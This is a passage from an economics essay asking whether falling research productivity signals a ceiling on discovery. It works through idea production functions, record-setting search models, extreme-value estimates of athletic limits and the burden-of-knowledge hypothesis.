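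Such entries became rarer as record-keeping improved, which lowered the average score. Excluding them almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) answered their critics by running the critics' regression, which has a separate term for works without references. Disruptiveness scores still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Park and colleagues call this a large decline, since the average paper scores 0.040 and the average Nobel-winning paper 0.131.

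It is large compared with the differences between papers, but small compared with the original claim. Average scores in the physical sciences had originally fallen by 0.36, more than four times the decline that remains for papers. Much more of the decline in patents survives. (The comparison is rough, because the regression also adjusts for changes in citation habits.)

Both sides published in *Nature* in August 2026. INSEAD, Park's business school, says a fifth of the works in the critics' sample are non-research items such as editorials and obituaries, which have no references to miss. The critics gave their published version a milder title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics' work, told VUB, the group's university, that the correction doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking.

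Other critics doubt the index itself. According to The Economist, Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue that citation inflation should lower the average score even if research is no less disruptive, because a growing literature gives papers more to cite. Their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* in October that the dispute was not fully resolved but showed signs of a possible compromise.

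Even a real decline in the average would be weak evidence of a ceiling. Park and colleagues accept that breakthroughs still happen and make up a shrinking share of a fast-growing literature. If the number of routine papers grows while the number of breakthroughs each year stays the same, the average falls.

### What a theory of ceilings has to explain

Each percentage gain in transistor counts and crop yields takes more research than it used to, and researchers can measure these gains physically, without relying on patents or citations. New drugs are the clearest case of absolute output falling, with approvals per effective researcher down fivefold. The absolute decline is larger for the whole economy, but weaker competition and other obstacles to using ideas may account for some of it.

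In the best available data, the number of breakthrough patents per research dollar has tripled. A shortage of remaining discoveries could produce the declines in research productivity, but we would expect it to reduce breakthrough patents per dollar too.

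## If each discovery makes the next one harder, is the number of discoveries finite?

It doesn't follow that the number of discoveries is finite. In the equation that growth economists normally use, discoveries can get harder forever and research can still push technology past any level. If we add a ceiling to the equation, we can work out how close to it the US economy would have to be to explain the 41-fold fall in research productivity.

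### How past ideas affect new ones

The older form of the idea production function gives the absolute amount that research adds to technology each year:

dA/dt = R × A^φ,

where R is research effort, in units that make any constant equal to 1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R × A^(φ − 1) = R × A^(−β).

The two forms are therefore the same equation, with β = 1 − φ. Jones (2021) says in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that he goes back and forth between them.

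Suppose technology doubles while the number of researchers stays the same. The table shows what happens to each researcher's output, first in absolute amounts and then as a proportional improvement.

| φ | β | Absolute output per researcher | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | doubles | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | rises 74% | falls 13% |
| 0 | 1 | unchanged | halves |
| −2 | 3 | falls to a quarter | falls to an eighth |

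When φ is between 0 and 1, old ideas help researchers find new ones, but research productivity still falls. Semiconductors are an example, with φ at about 0.8. The row with φ at 0 corresponds to the bricklayer's wall. Jones puts φ for the US economy at about −2, in the fishing-out range below 0.

### Solving the equation

Jones solves the equation by moving everything that involves A to one side:

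A^(β − 1) dA = R dt.

Adding up both sides over time gives (A^β − A0^β)/β = K, where A0 is the starting level of technology and K is all the research that people have done since then. Rearranging,

A = (A0^β + βK)^(1/β).

According to this solution, the level of technology depends only on the starting point and the total amount of research, not on when people did it. The level has no upper limit for any positive β. Solving the equation for K gives the research needed to reach any higher level, such as a million times A0. That amount may be absurdly large, but it is always finite.

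With β at 3 and technology starting at 1, the first doubling takes (8 − 1)/3, or 2⅓, units of research. The second takes (64 − 8)/3, or 18⅔, and the third takes 149⅓. Each doubling takes 8 times as much research as the one before, and this pattern continues without end. In general the multiple is 2^β, so with the chip industry's β of 0.2, each doubling takes only 15 per cent more research than the last.

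An eightfold increase each time is severe. If research effort stayed constant and technology initially grew by 1 per cent a year, the first doubling would take 233 years, the second about 1,900 and the third about 15,000. People living through the third doubling might reasonably but wrongly believe that technology had reached its limit.

Growing research effort can sustain technological growth even when φ is negative, as Fernald and Jones point out in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014). If β is 3 and effort grows by 3 per cent a year, technology can grow by 1 per cent a year forever.

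If technology starts out growing faster than this long-run rate, its growth slows towards it. Jones considers a case where growth starts at 2 per cent and the long-run rate is 1 per cent. Growth falls halfway, to 1.5 per cent, in about 14 years if β is 3 and in about 200 years if β is 0.2. A noticeable slowdown within a couple of decades is therefore normal in a model with no ceiling.

Technology can also level off in this model, but only if the total amount of future research is limited. Jones considers a case where the number of researchers falls at a constant rate because the population is shrinking. Suppose β is 3, technology is growing by 1 per cent a year, and research effort starts to fall by 1 per cent a year. Technology then approaches a level 59 per cent above where it started. Even if β were 0, so that ideas got no harder to find, it would level off at about 2.7 times its starting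 level. In both cases, technology levels off because the number of researchers dwindles, even though the supply of ideas is unlimited.

### Fishing out without running out

People often take a negative φ to mean that only finitely many ideas exist. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, go further. For any φ below 1, they compare hiring more researchers to sending more fishermen to a pond with no fish.

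In Jones's equation, fishing out makes each discovery harder but doesn't limit the total number. If φ is −1, the catch per hour is proportional to 1/A, where A is the number of fish already caught. The hundredth fish then takes about 100 times as long as the first, and the hundred-and-first takes about 101 times as long, but the catch can keep growing indefinitely. The metaphor can suggest a limit because a real pond holds a finite number of fish. In Jones's pond of 100 fish, the catch per hour might be proportional to the fraction of fish left, 1 − A/100, and the total could never exceed 100.

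Adding researchers also helps. With β at 3, doubling the total amount of research eventually leaves technology about 26 per cent higher than it would otherwise be. That is a poor return, but there would be no return at all if nothing were left to discover.

The same reasoning applies if we count discoveries one by one. In a quality-ladder model, each discovery raises technology by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 1 per cent, technology doubles about every 70 discoveries. Since the doublings never end, the number of discoveries is infinite.

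### Adding a ceiling

The simplest way to put a true ceiling into the equation is to borrow the factor from the real pond:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β) × (1 − A/Ā),

where Ā is the highest level that technology can reach. The new factor is close to 1 when technology is far below the ceiling and falls to 0 at the ceiling. (The number of discoveries could still be infinite, since technology could creep towards Ā in ever smaller steps.)

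Research productivity now falls for two reasons. The table shows the effect of each for β = 3, as technology rises from 1 to 99 per cent of its ceiling.

| Technology as a share of the ceiling | Fall in research productivity from A^(−3) | Fall from the ceiling factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1,000-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 10% to 50% | 125-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 50% to 90% | 5.8-fold | 5-fold |
| 90% to 99% | 1.3-fold | 10-fold |

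The ceiling has almost no effect on research productivity for most of technology's growth toward it. As technology grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the ceiling, research productivity falls 1,100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold if there were no ceiling. No economist could detect that difference in real data. The ceiling becomes the larger cause of the decline only when technology is close to it.

### Is the US economy already close to a ceiling?

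Suppose that the ceiling explains the entire decline in US research productivity, so that β is 0. Research productivity is then proportional to 1 − A/Ā, the distance that remains. Write a for the economy's position at the end of the data, as a share of the ceiling. Since technology roughly tripled over the period, it started at a/3. For research productivity to fall 41-fold,

(1 − a/3) / (1 − a) = 41,

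which gives a = 0.984. The economy would have been at about 98 per cent of its ceiling, with less than 2 per cent of growth left, ever.

The data used by Bloom and colleagues end in 2014, so we can check this against later growth. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Business Sector* (2025), the index of TFP rises 9 per cent, from 98.5 in 2014 to 107.6 in 2024. That is about five times as much as this version of the ceiling allows. Growth has also sped up, from 0.6 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019 to 1.0 per cent a year from 2019 to 2025, according to the bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which leaves out farms.

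A defender of the ceiling would have to attribute most of the growth since 2014 to the other influences on TFP, which the bureau says include efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses. Jones roughly estimates that better use of people's talents and other resources has added 0.3 percentage points a year since the 1950s. Subtracting that for ten years still leaves growth of about 6 per cent. The official figures also understate what new ideas contribute, because they treat R&D as a kind of capital and so subtract part of that contribution.

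The shape of the ceiling factor is a more serious weakness. There is no evidence that research productivity would fall in a straight line as technology approached its limit. If it fell with the square of the remaining distance, the same calculation would put the economy at 89 per cent of its ceiling, with 12 per cent of growth left. Growth since 2014 would have used up most, but not all, of that. So the check refutes the simplest pure-ceiling model, but a slightly different one is still barely consistent with the growth since 2014.

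Models that combine a ceiling with rising difficulty fit the evidence much more easily. Every row of the next table uses the straight-line factor and reproduces the 41-fold decline exactly.

| Position at the end of the data, as a share of the ceiling | Growth left | β needed |
|---|---|---|
| no ceiling | unlimited | 3.4 |
| 30% | 233% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 100% | 2.9 |
| 75% | 33% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 11% | 1.6 |
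| 95% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 98% | 2% | 0 |

Growth since 2014 is evidence against the economy having been at 95 per cent or more of its ceiling that year, and an economy that was at 90 per cent would now have very little room left. But we can't tell from this growth whether the ceiling is 33 per cent above the 2014 level, 233 per cent above it, or absent. Assuming a ceiling at twice the 2014 level lowers the required β only from 3.4 to 2.9, and economists don't know β precisely enough to detect such a ceiling from the decline in research productivity alone.

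### How well can economists measure β?

The usual method, dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the growth of technology, assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. That may be too generous, since two laboratories can easily chase the same drug. Economists allow for duplication with another parameter, λ (lambda):

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β).

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the growth rate by about 41 per cent, and if λ is 0, the number of researchers has no effect.

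When research effort and technology both grow steadily, λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that US TFP grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so the ratio of β to λ is about 3.7. Steady growth reveals only this ratio, not β or λ separately. If λ is 1, β is 3.7 and fishing out is heavy. If λ is 0.2, β is only about 0.7 and φ is positive, which means that past ideas help researchers, but researchers mostly get in each other's way.

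To separate the two parameters, economists need years in which technology and research effort moved differently. There were hardly any such years, and the two series have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 annual observations provide only about as much information about the separate parameters as 3 observations of uncorrelated series would.

Erdil and colleagues nevertheless fitted a version of the equation that allows for random ups and downs in TFP. Their best estimate of β is 5.4, with a standard error of about 2.5. Two standard errors either way gives a range from roughly 0.4 to 10.4, so the data don't show whether φ is negative. Their estimate of λ is 1.3, with a standard error above 0.8, and they could not reject the hypothesis that λ is 0. They conclude that these data alone provide only weak evidence that measured research effort affects TFP at all.

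This problem is less serious than it sounds, because we know from outside the data that research produced transistors and vaccines. We can't tell from that how large λ is. But if we accept that λ is above 0, the ratio of λ to β is fairly well measured, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. At that ratio, doubling the level of technology along a path of steady growth takes about 16 times the research effort. The evidence that progress needs ever more research is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of β.

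The inputs to these calculations are also uncertain. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, which has good historical data, but could not decide which research to count, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed. Measuring A can be just as hard. Erdil and colleagues point out that one estimate of Chinese TFP growth from 1978 to 2004 is 3.6 per cent a year, while another, based on different GDP figures, is around zero.

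Other methods have produced very different estimates of φ. Almeida and colleagues collect estimates that include −2.1 from the published article by Bloom and colleagues and 0.98 from a study of 26 countries between 1870 and 2010 by James Ang and Jakob Madsen. Much of that gap arises because Ang and Madsen's equation divides research effort by a measure of how many products the economy makes. In their model, research productivity can fall because research is spread across more products, even if φ is close to 1.

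Klüppel and Knott (2023) put φ between 1.02 and 1.24. With φ above 1, β is negative, and a fixed number of researchers would produce faster and faster growth. Yet they also found that research productivity had declined. They suspect that firms have become worse at organising their R&D. This is possible, but the effect would have to be large enough to outweigh the growing help from past ideas.

### Why the past curve may not continue

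Even a perfect estimate of β would describe only the levels of technology that the economy has already passed through. Fernald and Jones write the idea production function more generally as

dA/dt = R × f(A),

where f can be any curve. Economists usually choose A^φ because it is easy to work with and allows steady growth, but nothing guarantees that real research follows it.

Fernald and Jones sketch a curve that slopes downwards until today and then splits into several possible futures. It might keep falling. It might turn upwards, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. It might rise and fall in waves, as general-purpose technologies such as electricity or computing open up new fields and researchers then work through them. Or researchers might run out of ideas, and the curve would drop to zero. Jones used the same sketch in *How I Work and Other Random Points* (2023), a set of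 slides for other economists.

In their scenario, ideas become easier to find for a while and then run out, so research productivity would be rising shortly before discovery ended. The present decline in research productivity does not establish that a ceiling is near, and if this scenario is possible, a recovery would not rule one out.

The US data are especially weak evidence on this question because they cover only a threefold rise in technology. If the ceiling were at six times the 1930s level, technology could double only once more, but the ceiling would account for less than a factor of 2 in the 41-fold decline in research productivity so far.

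## Does a falling rate of improvement show that the best possible result is near?

A falling rate of improvement does not on its own show that the best possible result is near. When people search at random and keep only the best result so far, improvements become rarer at the same rate whether or not there is a limit to what they could find. The size of the improvements is better evidence, but finding a limit that way takes a lot of data, and a new search method can change the limit.

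### Research as a series of random draws

The idea of treating research as a search came from sugarcane breeding. Breeders raise thousands of seedlings, test them, and propagate any that beat the varieties farmers already grow. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) described each trial as a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques. A draw changes what farmers do only if it is better than every earlier one.

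Returns diminish in this model because the standard to beat keeps rising. If the best variety so far is better than 99 per cent of all possible seedlings, 1 trial in 100 brings an improvement. Once breeders have a variety better than 99.9 per cent of them, only 1 trial in 1,000 does, even though the seedlings are no worse than before.

Samuel Kortum used the same idea to explain why American patents per researcher had fallen while productivity kept growing. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) reports that the number of scientists and engineers doing industrial research grew by 3.6 per cent a year between 1957 and 1989. Over the same period, TFP in private business grew fairly steadily, by 1.3 per cent a year, but the number of inventions that Americans patented each year hardly changed. The published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*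 (Kortum, 1997), reports that research employment rose sixfold over four decades.

The flat patent count didn't fit growth models in which more researchers produce more inventions. It also raised the bricklayer problem, which is that productivity growth should have faded if each patent added the same amount to knowledge.

In Kortum's explanation, an idea earns a patent only if it beats all earlier ideas for the same product, so patents get harder to obtain as technology improves. But each patent is, on average, a constant percentage improvement, so a steady flow of patents gives steady growth.

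### Why records become rare

Suppose researchers have made N independent draws from one continuous distribution. Ties have zero probability, so exactly one draw is the best. Every order of the draws is equally likely, so the best is as likely to come last as in any other position. The chance that the latest draw is a record is therefore 1/N, which determines how quickly patents get harder to obtain.

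The tenth draw has a 1 in 10 chance of setting a record, and the thousandth a 1 in 1,000 chance. The proof does not depend on the distribution's shape or on whether it has an upper limit, so the falling frequency of improvements is not evidence for or against a ceiling.

The result holds even for a finite stock of techniques. If there are 1,000 possible techniques, all of different quality, and researchers try each once in random order, the 900th trial still has a 1 in 900 chance of setting a record. The frequency of records would not show that only 100 techniques were left.

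The expected number of records after N draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, or roughly ln N + 0.58, which is 5.2 records after 100 draws and 9.8 after 10,000. Each doubling of the number of draws adds about 0.7 of a record, so a steady flow of records requires total research to keep doubling. If research grows by 3.6 per cent a year, each product eventually has an average of 0.036 patents a year. An economy with 1,000 products then produces a constant average of 36 patents a year while the number of researchers keeps rising.

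### The size of the improvements

The shape of the distribution does affect how large the improvements are. Consider three possibilities:

- In a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, every quality in that range is equally likely, and 1 is the ceiling.
- In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that a draw exceeds q is e^(−q). There is no ceiling, but only about 1 draw in 22,000 exceeds 10.
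- In a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 3, the chance of exceeding q is q^(−3). There is no ceiling, and 1 draw in 1,000 exceeds 10.

The table shows the expected quality of the best draw.

| Distribution | Ceiling | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| Exponential | none | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Pareto | none | 6.3 | 29 | 135 |

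The expected number of records is the same in every row. But going from 100 draws to 10,000 improves the best result by only 1 per cent in the uniform case, while it nearly doubles it in the exponential case and multiplies it by 4.6 in the Pareto case.

Single records show the same pattern. In the uniform case, a new record on average closes half the remaining distance to the ceiling. In the exponential case, the average gain is 1, however high the old record was, and in the Pareto case it is 50 per cent of the old record.

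Shrinking percentage gains therefore do not establish a ceiling, since they also occur in the exponential case. Shrinking absolute gains do not establish one either. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has no upper limit, yet the expected best of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 draws is about 2.5, 3.9 and 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the second hundredfold increase in research adds less than the first. To detect a ceiling, we would have to measure how quickly the gains shrink.

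Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, measures this with an index, γ (gamma), of how heavy a distribution's upper tail is. *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics* (Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana, 2011) sets out three classes. A distribution has a finite upper limit if γ is below 0 and no upper limit if γ is above 0. If γ is exactly 0, it may or may not have one. The index is −1 for the uniform distribution, 0 for the exponential and the normal, and 1/3 for the Pareto distribution in the table.

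### Are good ideas more like heights or incomes?

Charles Jones explains the difference between thin and heavy tails with an example in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones, 2004). Suppose we measure people at random and the tallest so far is 6 feet 6 inches. If we find someone taller, that person is unlikely to be more than 5 per cent taller, and the chance of such a large gap falls as the record rises. If we record incomes instead, the chance that a new record beats the old one by more than 5 per cent is about the same however high the old record is.

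In a search model, steady exponential growth requires ideas to be like incomes. If the flow of patents is constant and productivity grows at a constant rate, the average patent has to be the same percentage improvement whether technology is primitive or advanced. Write S(q) for the chance that a draw exceeds q. The chance that a new idea is at least y times as good as the old record x, given that it beats the record, is S(xy)/S(x). For this not to depend on x, it must equal S(y), so that

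S(xy) = S(x) × S(y).

Only powers of q satisfy this equation, which makes the distribution Pareto.

With a Pareto exponent of 3, the best technique improves with the cube root of the total number of draws. If total research grows by 3.6 per cent a year, technology grows by 1.2 per cent a year. This is the same growth path as in the last section when β is 3. An exponent of about 2.8 would match the 1.3 per cent growth in US private business.

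With a thinner tail, the growth rate declines towards zero even if research keeps growing. If the tail is exponential, the best technique improves with the logarithm of total research, so exponentially growing research raises technology by the same amount each year. That would produce the linear growth that Philippon found in TFP and explain why research effort had to grow so much to sustain it. The argument for a Pareto tail therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that past growth was exponential.

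Direct evidence on the tail is limited. The studies of patent values and citations that Jones reviewed either support the Pareto distribution or cannot easily distinguish it from the lognormal, whose tail is too thin for steady growth. In one study, a Pareto distribution fitted German and American patents worth more than about $500,000, while a lognormal fitted the whole range better. The studies also mostly measure what a patent is worth to its owner, which may differ from how much it improves technology.

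Kortum's model also fits the amount of research poorly. When Kortum chose an exponent that matched US productivity growth, the model predicted at least four times as much research as American industry was doing. A much thinner tail gave the right amount, but then research accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of productivity growth. Kortum suggests that firms may do less research than the model predicts because competitors copy their inventions.

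### A ceiling beyond the observed range

Even if a Pareto distribution fitted past results perfectly, there could be a maximum quality somewhere above the best technique found so far. Under the Pareto distribution in the table, only one draw in a million has a quality above 100, so a ceiling at 100 would have a 99 per cent chance of making no difference to what researchers saw in their first 10,000 draws.

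The cut-off would make a large difference later. If total research grows by 3.6 per cent a year, going from 10,000 draws to a million takes 128 years. With the cut-off, the expected best technique is then about 83 instead of 135, and it can never exceed 100.

The size of the improvements gives little early warning of a ceiling. Without a ceiling, 86 per cent of records beat the old one by more than 5 per cent. With a ceiling of 100, the figure is 84 per cent when the best technique stands at 50, a difference that would take thousands of records to detect. The figure drops to 50 per cent only when the best technique reaches 90.

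### How much data does it take to find a limit?

Statisticians have tried to estimate limits of this kind in athletics, where good data are unusually plentiful. Even there, Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, rejected using the history of the world record alone because it provides too few data. They collected 25,244 race times that 5,618 men recorded over 100 metres between 1991 and 2023, and based their estimate on roughly the fastest 5 per cent (about 1,260 times).

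They converted the times to speeds and ranked them. If γ is −0.2, which is about what they found, plotting speed against rank to the power 0.2 gives nearly a straight line. Extending the line to rank zero gives the highest possible speed. They repeated the estimate with different shares of the data, from 3 to 7 per cent, and the median limit was 9.56 seconds, just below Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. They put the limit at no less than 9.49 seconds with 95 per cent confidence.

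Earlier estimates were quite different. In 2006 Tilburg University announced that John Einmahl and Jan Magnus had estimated a limit of 9.29 seconds from the personal bests of 970 men. *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory* (2009) put it at 9.51. The estimated limit has moved by 0.27 seconds since 2006, more than the world record has.

When γ is −0.2, the method needs roughly 100 top results to establish that there is a limit at all. The standard error of the usual estimate is then about 1 divided by the square root of the number of top results, if these are independent, so 100 results put γ two standard errors below zero. Locating the limit precisely takes many more results.

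A list of records would almost never be that long. By the formula above, 10,000 draws produce about 10 records, and 100 records would take about 10^43 draws. The method works in athletics because the lists also include thousands of runners who came close to the record. Most technologies have no comparable list of designs that came close to the best.

Another difficulty is that estimates of the limit can be wrong. In 2006, Einmahl and Magnus estimated from the personal bests of 1,546 men that the men's marathon record, then 2:04:55, could fall by at most 49 seconds. In April 2026, Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London (World Athletics, *Sawe breaks two-hour barrier with 1:59:30 world record at London Marathon*, 2026), more than four and a half minutes faster than the estimated limit.

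This doesn't necessarily mean the statistics were wrong. In *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006), Einmahl and Magnus said that their limits applied to current knowledge, equipment and drug rules, and running shoes have improved a lot since. In *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2022), Arderiu and de Fondeville let the distribution of top times shift from year to year and again when the new shoes arrived. They still found that the tail had a limit (γ was about −0.25), but the limit could move. They put the chance of an official marathon under two hours above 10 per cent only by 2025, which looks reasonable given that it happened in 2026.

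### When the distribution changes

The search model's most doubtful assumption is that the distribution of possible results is fixed, since new techniques can change it. Evenson and Kislev give an example from Barbados, where a breeding station tested sugarcane seedlings from random crosses from 1880 to 1939. The station released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. An observer in 1928 might well have concluded from those figures that sugarcane was close to its limit.

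In 1929 the station started a second programme, in which breeders chose the parent plants for particular traits. It released 14 commercially important varieties in ten years. The first five took about 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine about 2,700 each. Returns were diminishing again, but the old programme needed 13,000 seedlings per success over the same period.

Evenson and Kislev therefore gave basic research a separate role. It can raise the average quality of the draws, widen their spread or open a new distribution. The International Rice Research Institute, for example, widened the spread by collecting 15,000 varieties of rice for breeders to use. If basic research advances at a constant rate, technology in use eventually improves at that rate too, and the amount of applied research determines only how far the technology lags behind basic research.

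Without basic research, applied research eventually stops, even if the distribution has no ceiling. Suppose quality follows the exponential distribution above and the best technique stands at 5. One more trial brings an expected gain of e^(−5), or 0.0067 a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a permanent gain of that size is worth 0.13. If a trial costs 0.2, nobody will pay for it. If a new instrument halves the cost to 0.1, research becomes worthwhile again. Evenson and Kislev therefore treat the exhaustion of a technology as an economic condition that cheaper experiments can reverse.

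An instrument that only makes trials cheaper lets researchers draw more often from the same distribution. A new theory usually does more, because it also means the search is no longer blind. In Kortum's model, researchers cannot even choose which product to work on, whereas the Barbados breeders used what they knew about the parents to decide which seedlings to raise. Evenson and Kislev (2005) recall that the economist Zvi Griliches called the hybridisation of corn the "invention of a method of invention".

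Knowledge can also make records rarer than 1/N, even without a ceiling. If researchers can tell which techniques are promising and try those first, later draws will be worse than early ones, and the frequency of improvements will fall faster than under blind search.

Kortum's model also leaves out spillovers, the help that past discoveries give to later researchers. Kortum omitted them for simplicity and suggested that a fuller version could let each success improve the distribution of undiscovered techniques. Past research would then improve new ideas as well as raise the standard they have to beat.

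The frequency of records is useful evidence about whether the distribution of draws is improving, but not about a ceiling. If records arrive more often than 1/N, the draws must be getting better. If the distribution is fixed and research grows, patents per unit of research should fall. They did fall in the data Kortum used, but they rose for the average firm in Fort and colleagues' data. Padding could explain the rise, but so could a distribution that improves as knowledge accumulates.

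## Could the limits of human researchers explain the decline?

Human limits could explain much of the decline, though probably not all of it. In the search models of the last section, a researcher can draw a new idea as easily in 2000 as in 1930. But real researchers have to study for years first, and each discovery adds to what the next generation has to learn. If this is what slows research, there may be plenty left to discover.

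### A model of the burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of earlier sections) developed this idea in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2005). Nobody is born with the knowledge needed to do research, and as the frontier of knowledge advances, each generation has more to learn before reaching it. Children can inherit a factory from their parents, but they have to learn everything for themselves, at a limited speed and in a limited lifetime.

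The model arranges all fields of knowledge around a circle. Someone who decides to become an innovator picks a stretch of the circle and learns everything known there. The cost of this education depends on the person's breadth (the length of the stretch) multiplied by the depth of knowledge (how much there is to know at each point). Broader innovators are more productive because they have more facts and methods to combine, but they also pay for more schooling.

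Ideas then arrive at random, and each requires expertise over some stretch of the circle. An innovator with enough breadth carries out the idea alone, and one without it recruits teammates to cover the rest.

Suppose technology quadruples, and both incomes and the depth of knowledge quadruple with it. People in the model spend a constant share of their lifetime income on education, so they now spend four times as much. If the cost of education rises with the square of the amount learned, they learn only twice as much as their predecessors. Because fields are four times as deep, their knowledge is half as broad. An innovator who would once have known 20 per cent of the circle of knowledge now knows 10 per cent, and an idea that needs 30 per cent takes a team of three instead of two.

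In symbols adapted to those of earlier sections, with b for breadth, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = R^λ × A^χ × b^η.

Here χ (chi) measures how past discoveries affect researchers whose breadth stays the same, and η (eta) measures how much breadth helps. If breadth shrinks in proportion to A^(−s) as technology advances, then

β = 1 − χ + sη.

Economists who estimate β from productivity data get only this sum. The US figure of 3.4 could mean that ideas have become much harder to find and there is no burden (χ = −2.4 and sη = 0), or that a researcher of given breadth adds as much to technology as ever (χ = 0) and the burden accounts for the rest (sη = 2.4). Jones acknowledges that the two are hard to separate with productivity data alone, so he looks at inventors' careers.

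### Six predictions about inventors

The model predicts that, over time:

1. Innovators spend longer in education.
2. Their expertise becomes narrower.
3. They work in larger teams.

It also predicts that, at any one time:

4. Expertise is narrower in fields where knowledge is deeper.
5. Teams are larger in those fields.
6. Education takes equally long in every field.

Education lengthens even when the burden of knowledge isn't growing, because rising incomes make it more worthwhile. Researchers specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams only if the knowledge in their field deepens faster than the extra education can cover. Education takes equally long in every field because people move between fields until they can expect similar incomes, and people with similar incomes choose similar amounts of education. Those in deeper fields therefore specialize more narrowly instead of studying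 longer.

Jones tested the predictions on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 and found birth dates for about 55,000 of the inventors through a public website. *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* (Jones, 2010) adds figures for Nobel laureates and for great inventors listed in technological almanacs.

| Measure | Trend | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | +0.66 years per decade | 1985–1999 |
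| Lone inventors' chance of switching field between patents | −6% per decade | 1975–1993 |
| Inventors per patent, United States | +17% per decade | 1975–1999 |
| Age at Nobel-winning work | +5.8 years per century | 1873–1998 |
| Age of great inventors at their main achievement | +4.9 years per century | 1900–1991 |
| Nobel laureates' age at highest degree | +4.1 years per century | 1858–1990 |

Teams grew in all 36 technology categories, and lone inventors became less likely to switch fields in 34 of them. To measure the depth of knowledge behind a patent, Jones counted the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with higher counts had larger teams. Drug patents averaged 2.90 inventors and patents for amusement devices 1.41, yet the average age at first patent was 29 in 30 of the 36 categories. The ages are similar partly because Jones included only first patents by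 inventors within an age range of about ten years.

Jones finds it especially hard to explain why education has lengthened while expertise has narrowed, unless the burden of knowledge is growing. If reaching the frontier took no more knowledge than before, people who learn about fewer things should need less time to learn them.

Nobel laureates and great inventors have been making their great achievements at older ages, and the ageing of the scientific population accounts for about half of this trend. The other half reflects a fall in great achievements by people in their 20s and early 30s. Three in four laureates who did their winning work before 1900 had a PhD by age 25, compared with one in five of those who did it after 1980.

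### How much of the decline could the burden explain?

These trends look too small to account for the whole decline. An effective researcher in the United States now adds about a fourteenth as much to TFP as one did in the 1930s. Jones estimates that the age of peak achievement rose by about 8 years over the twentieth century. A researcher who starts at 33 instead of 25 and works until 65 loses a fifth of a career, which lowers lifetime output by a factor of only 1.25.

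Narrower expertise could matter more than shorter careers. If teams had grown by 17 per cent a decade since the 1930s, they would have tripled, which in the model suggests that breadth fell to about a third. If a researcher's contribution is proportional to breadth (η = 1), shorter careers and narrower expertise together lower output by a factor of 3.75, leaving a factor of nearly 4 unexplained. For the burden to explain the whole decline, halving a researcher's breadth would have to cut their contribution by a factor of nearly 5.

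The calculation is rough because teams can grow for other reasons and the patent trend may not extend back to the 1930s. The calculation also leaves out people who never become researchers. Jones calculates that for someone who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a delay of 6 to 8 years cuts the value of a scientific career by about half.

Jones also suggests that larger teams roughly account for a 50 per cent fall in patents per US research worker since 1975. But even 24 years of growth in team size at 17 per cent a decade would lower patents per inventor by only about 31 per cent.

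### Mathematics and the Soviet shock

Mathematicians need little equipment, so expensive laboratories cannot explain why they work in larger teams. In *The Specialization of Scientists*, Borjas and Doran divided mathematics and related theory into 63 fields. People who began publishing in the late 1940s worked in about 3.8 fields over the next 30 years, and those who began in the late 1970s worked in 2.9. The earliest group took 18 years to reach a third field, while people who started between 1969 and 1980 took about 30.

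Scientists might specialise simply because there are more of them, just as a large city supports more specialised shops. Borjas and Doran compared 44 countries and found a small effect of this kind. The fivefold increase in the number of scientists between the 1950s and the 1990s would have reduced the average number of fields per scientist by only 0.14.

Mathematicians also seem to draw on more earlier work before they publish. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) studied 48,851 researchers over 64 years and found that their age at first publication in a leading journal was rising. Brendel (2018) reports in *Die Last des Wissens* that the number of references in mathematicians' first single-author papers rose by about 0.28 a year. But the same count in the journal *Science* peaked in 1991 and then fell, and reference counts depend on citation habits as well as on learning. *A burden of knowledge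 creation in academic research* (Schweitzer and Brendel, 2021) found that economists were also getting older at their first publication.

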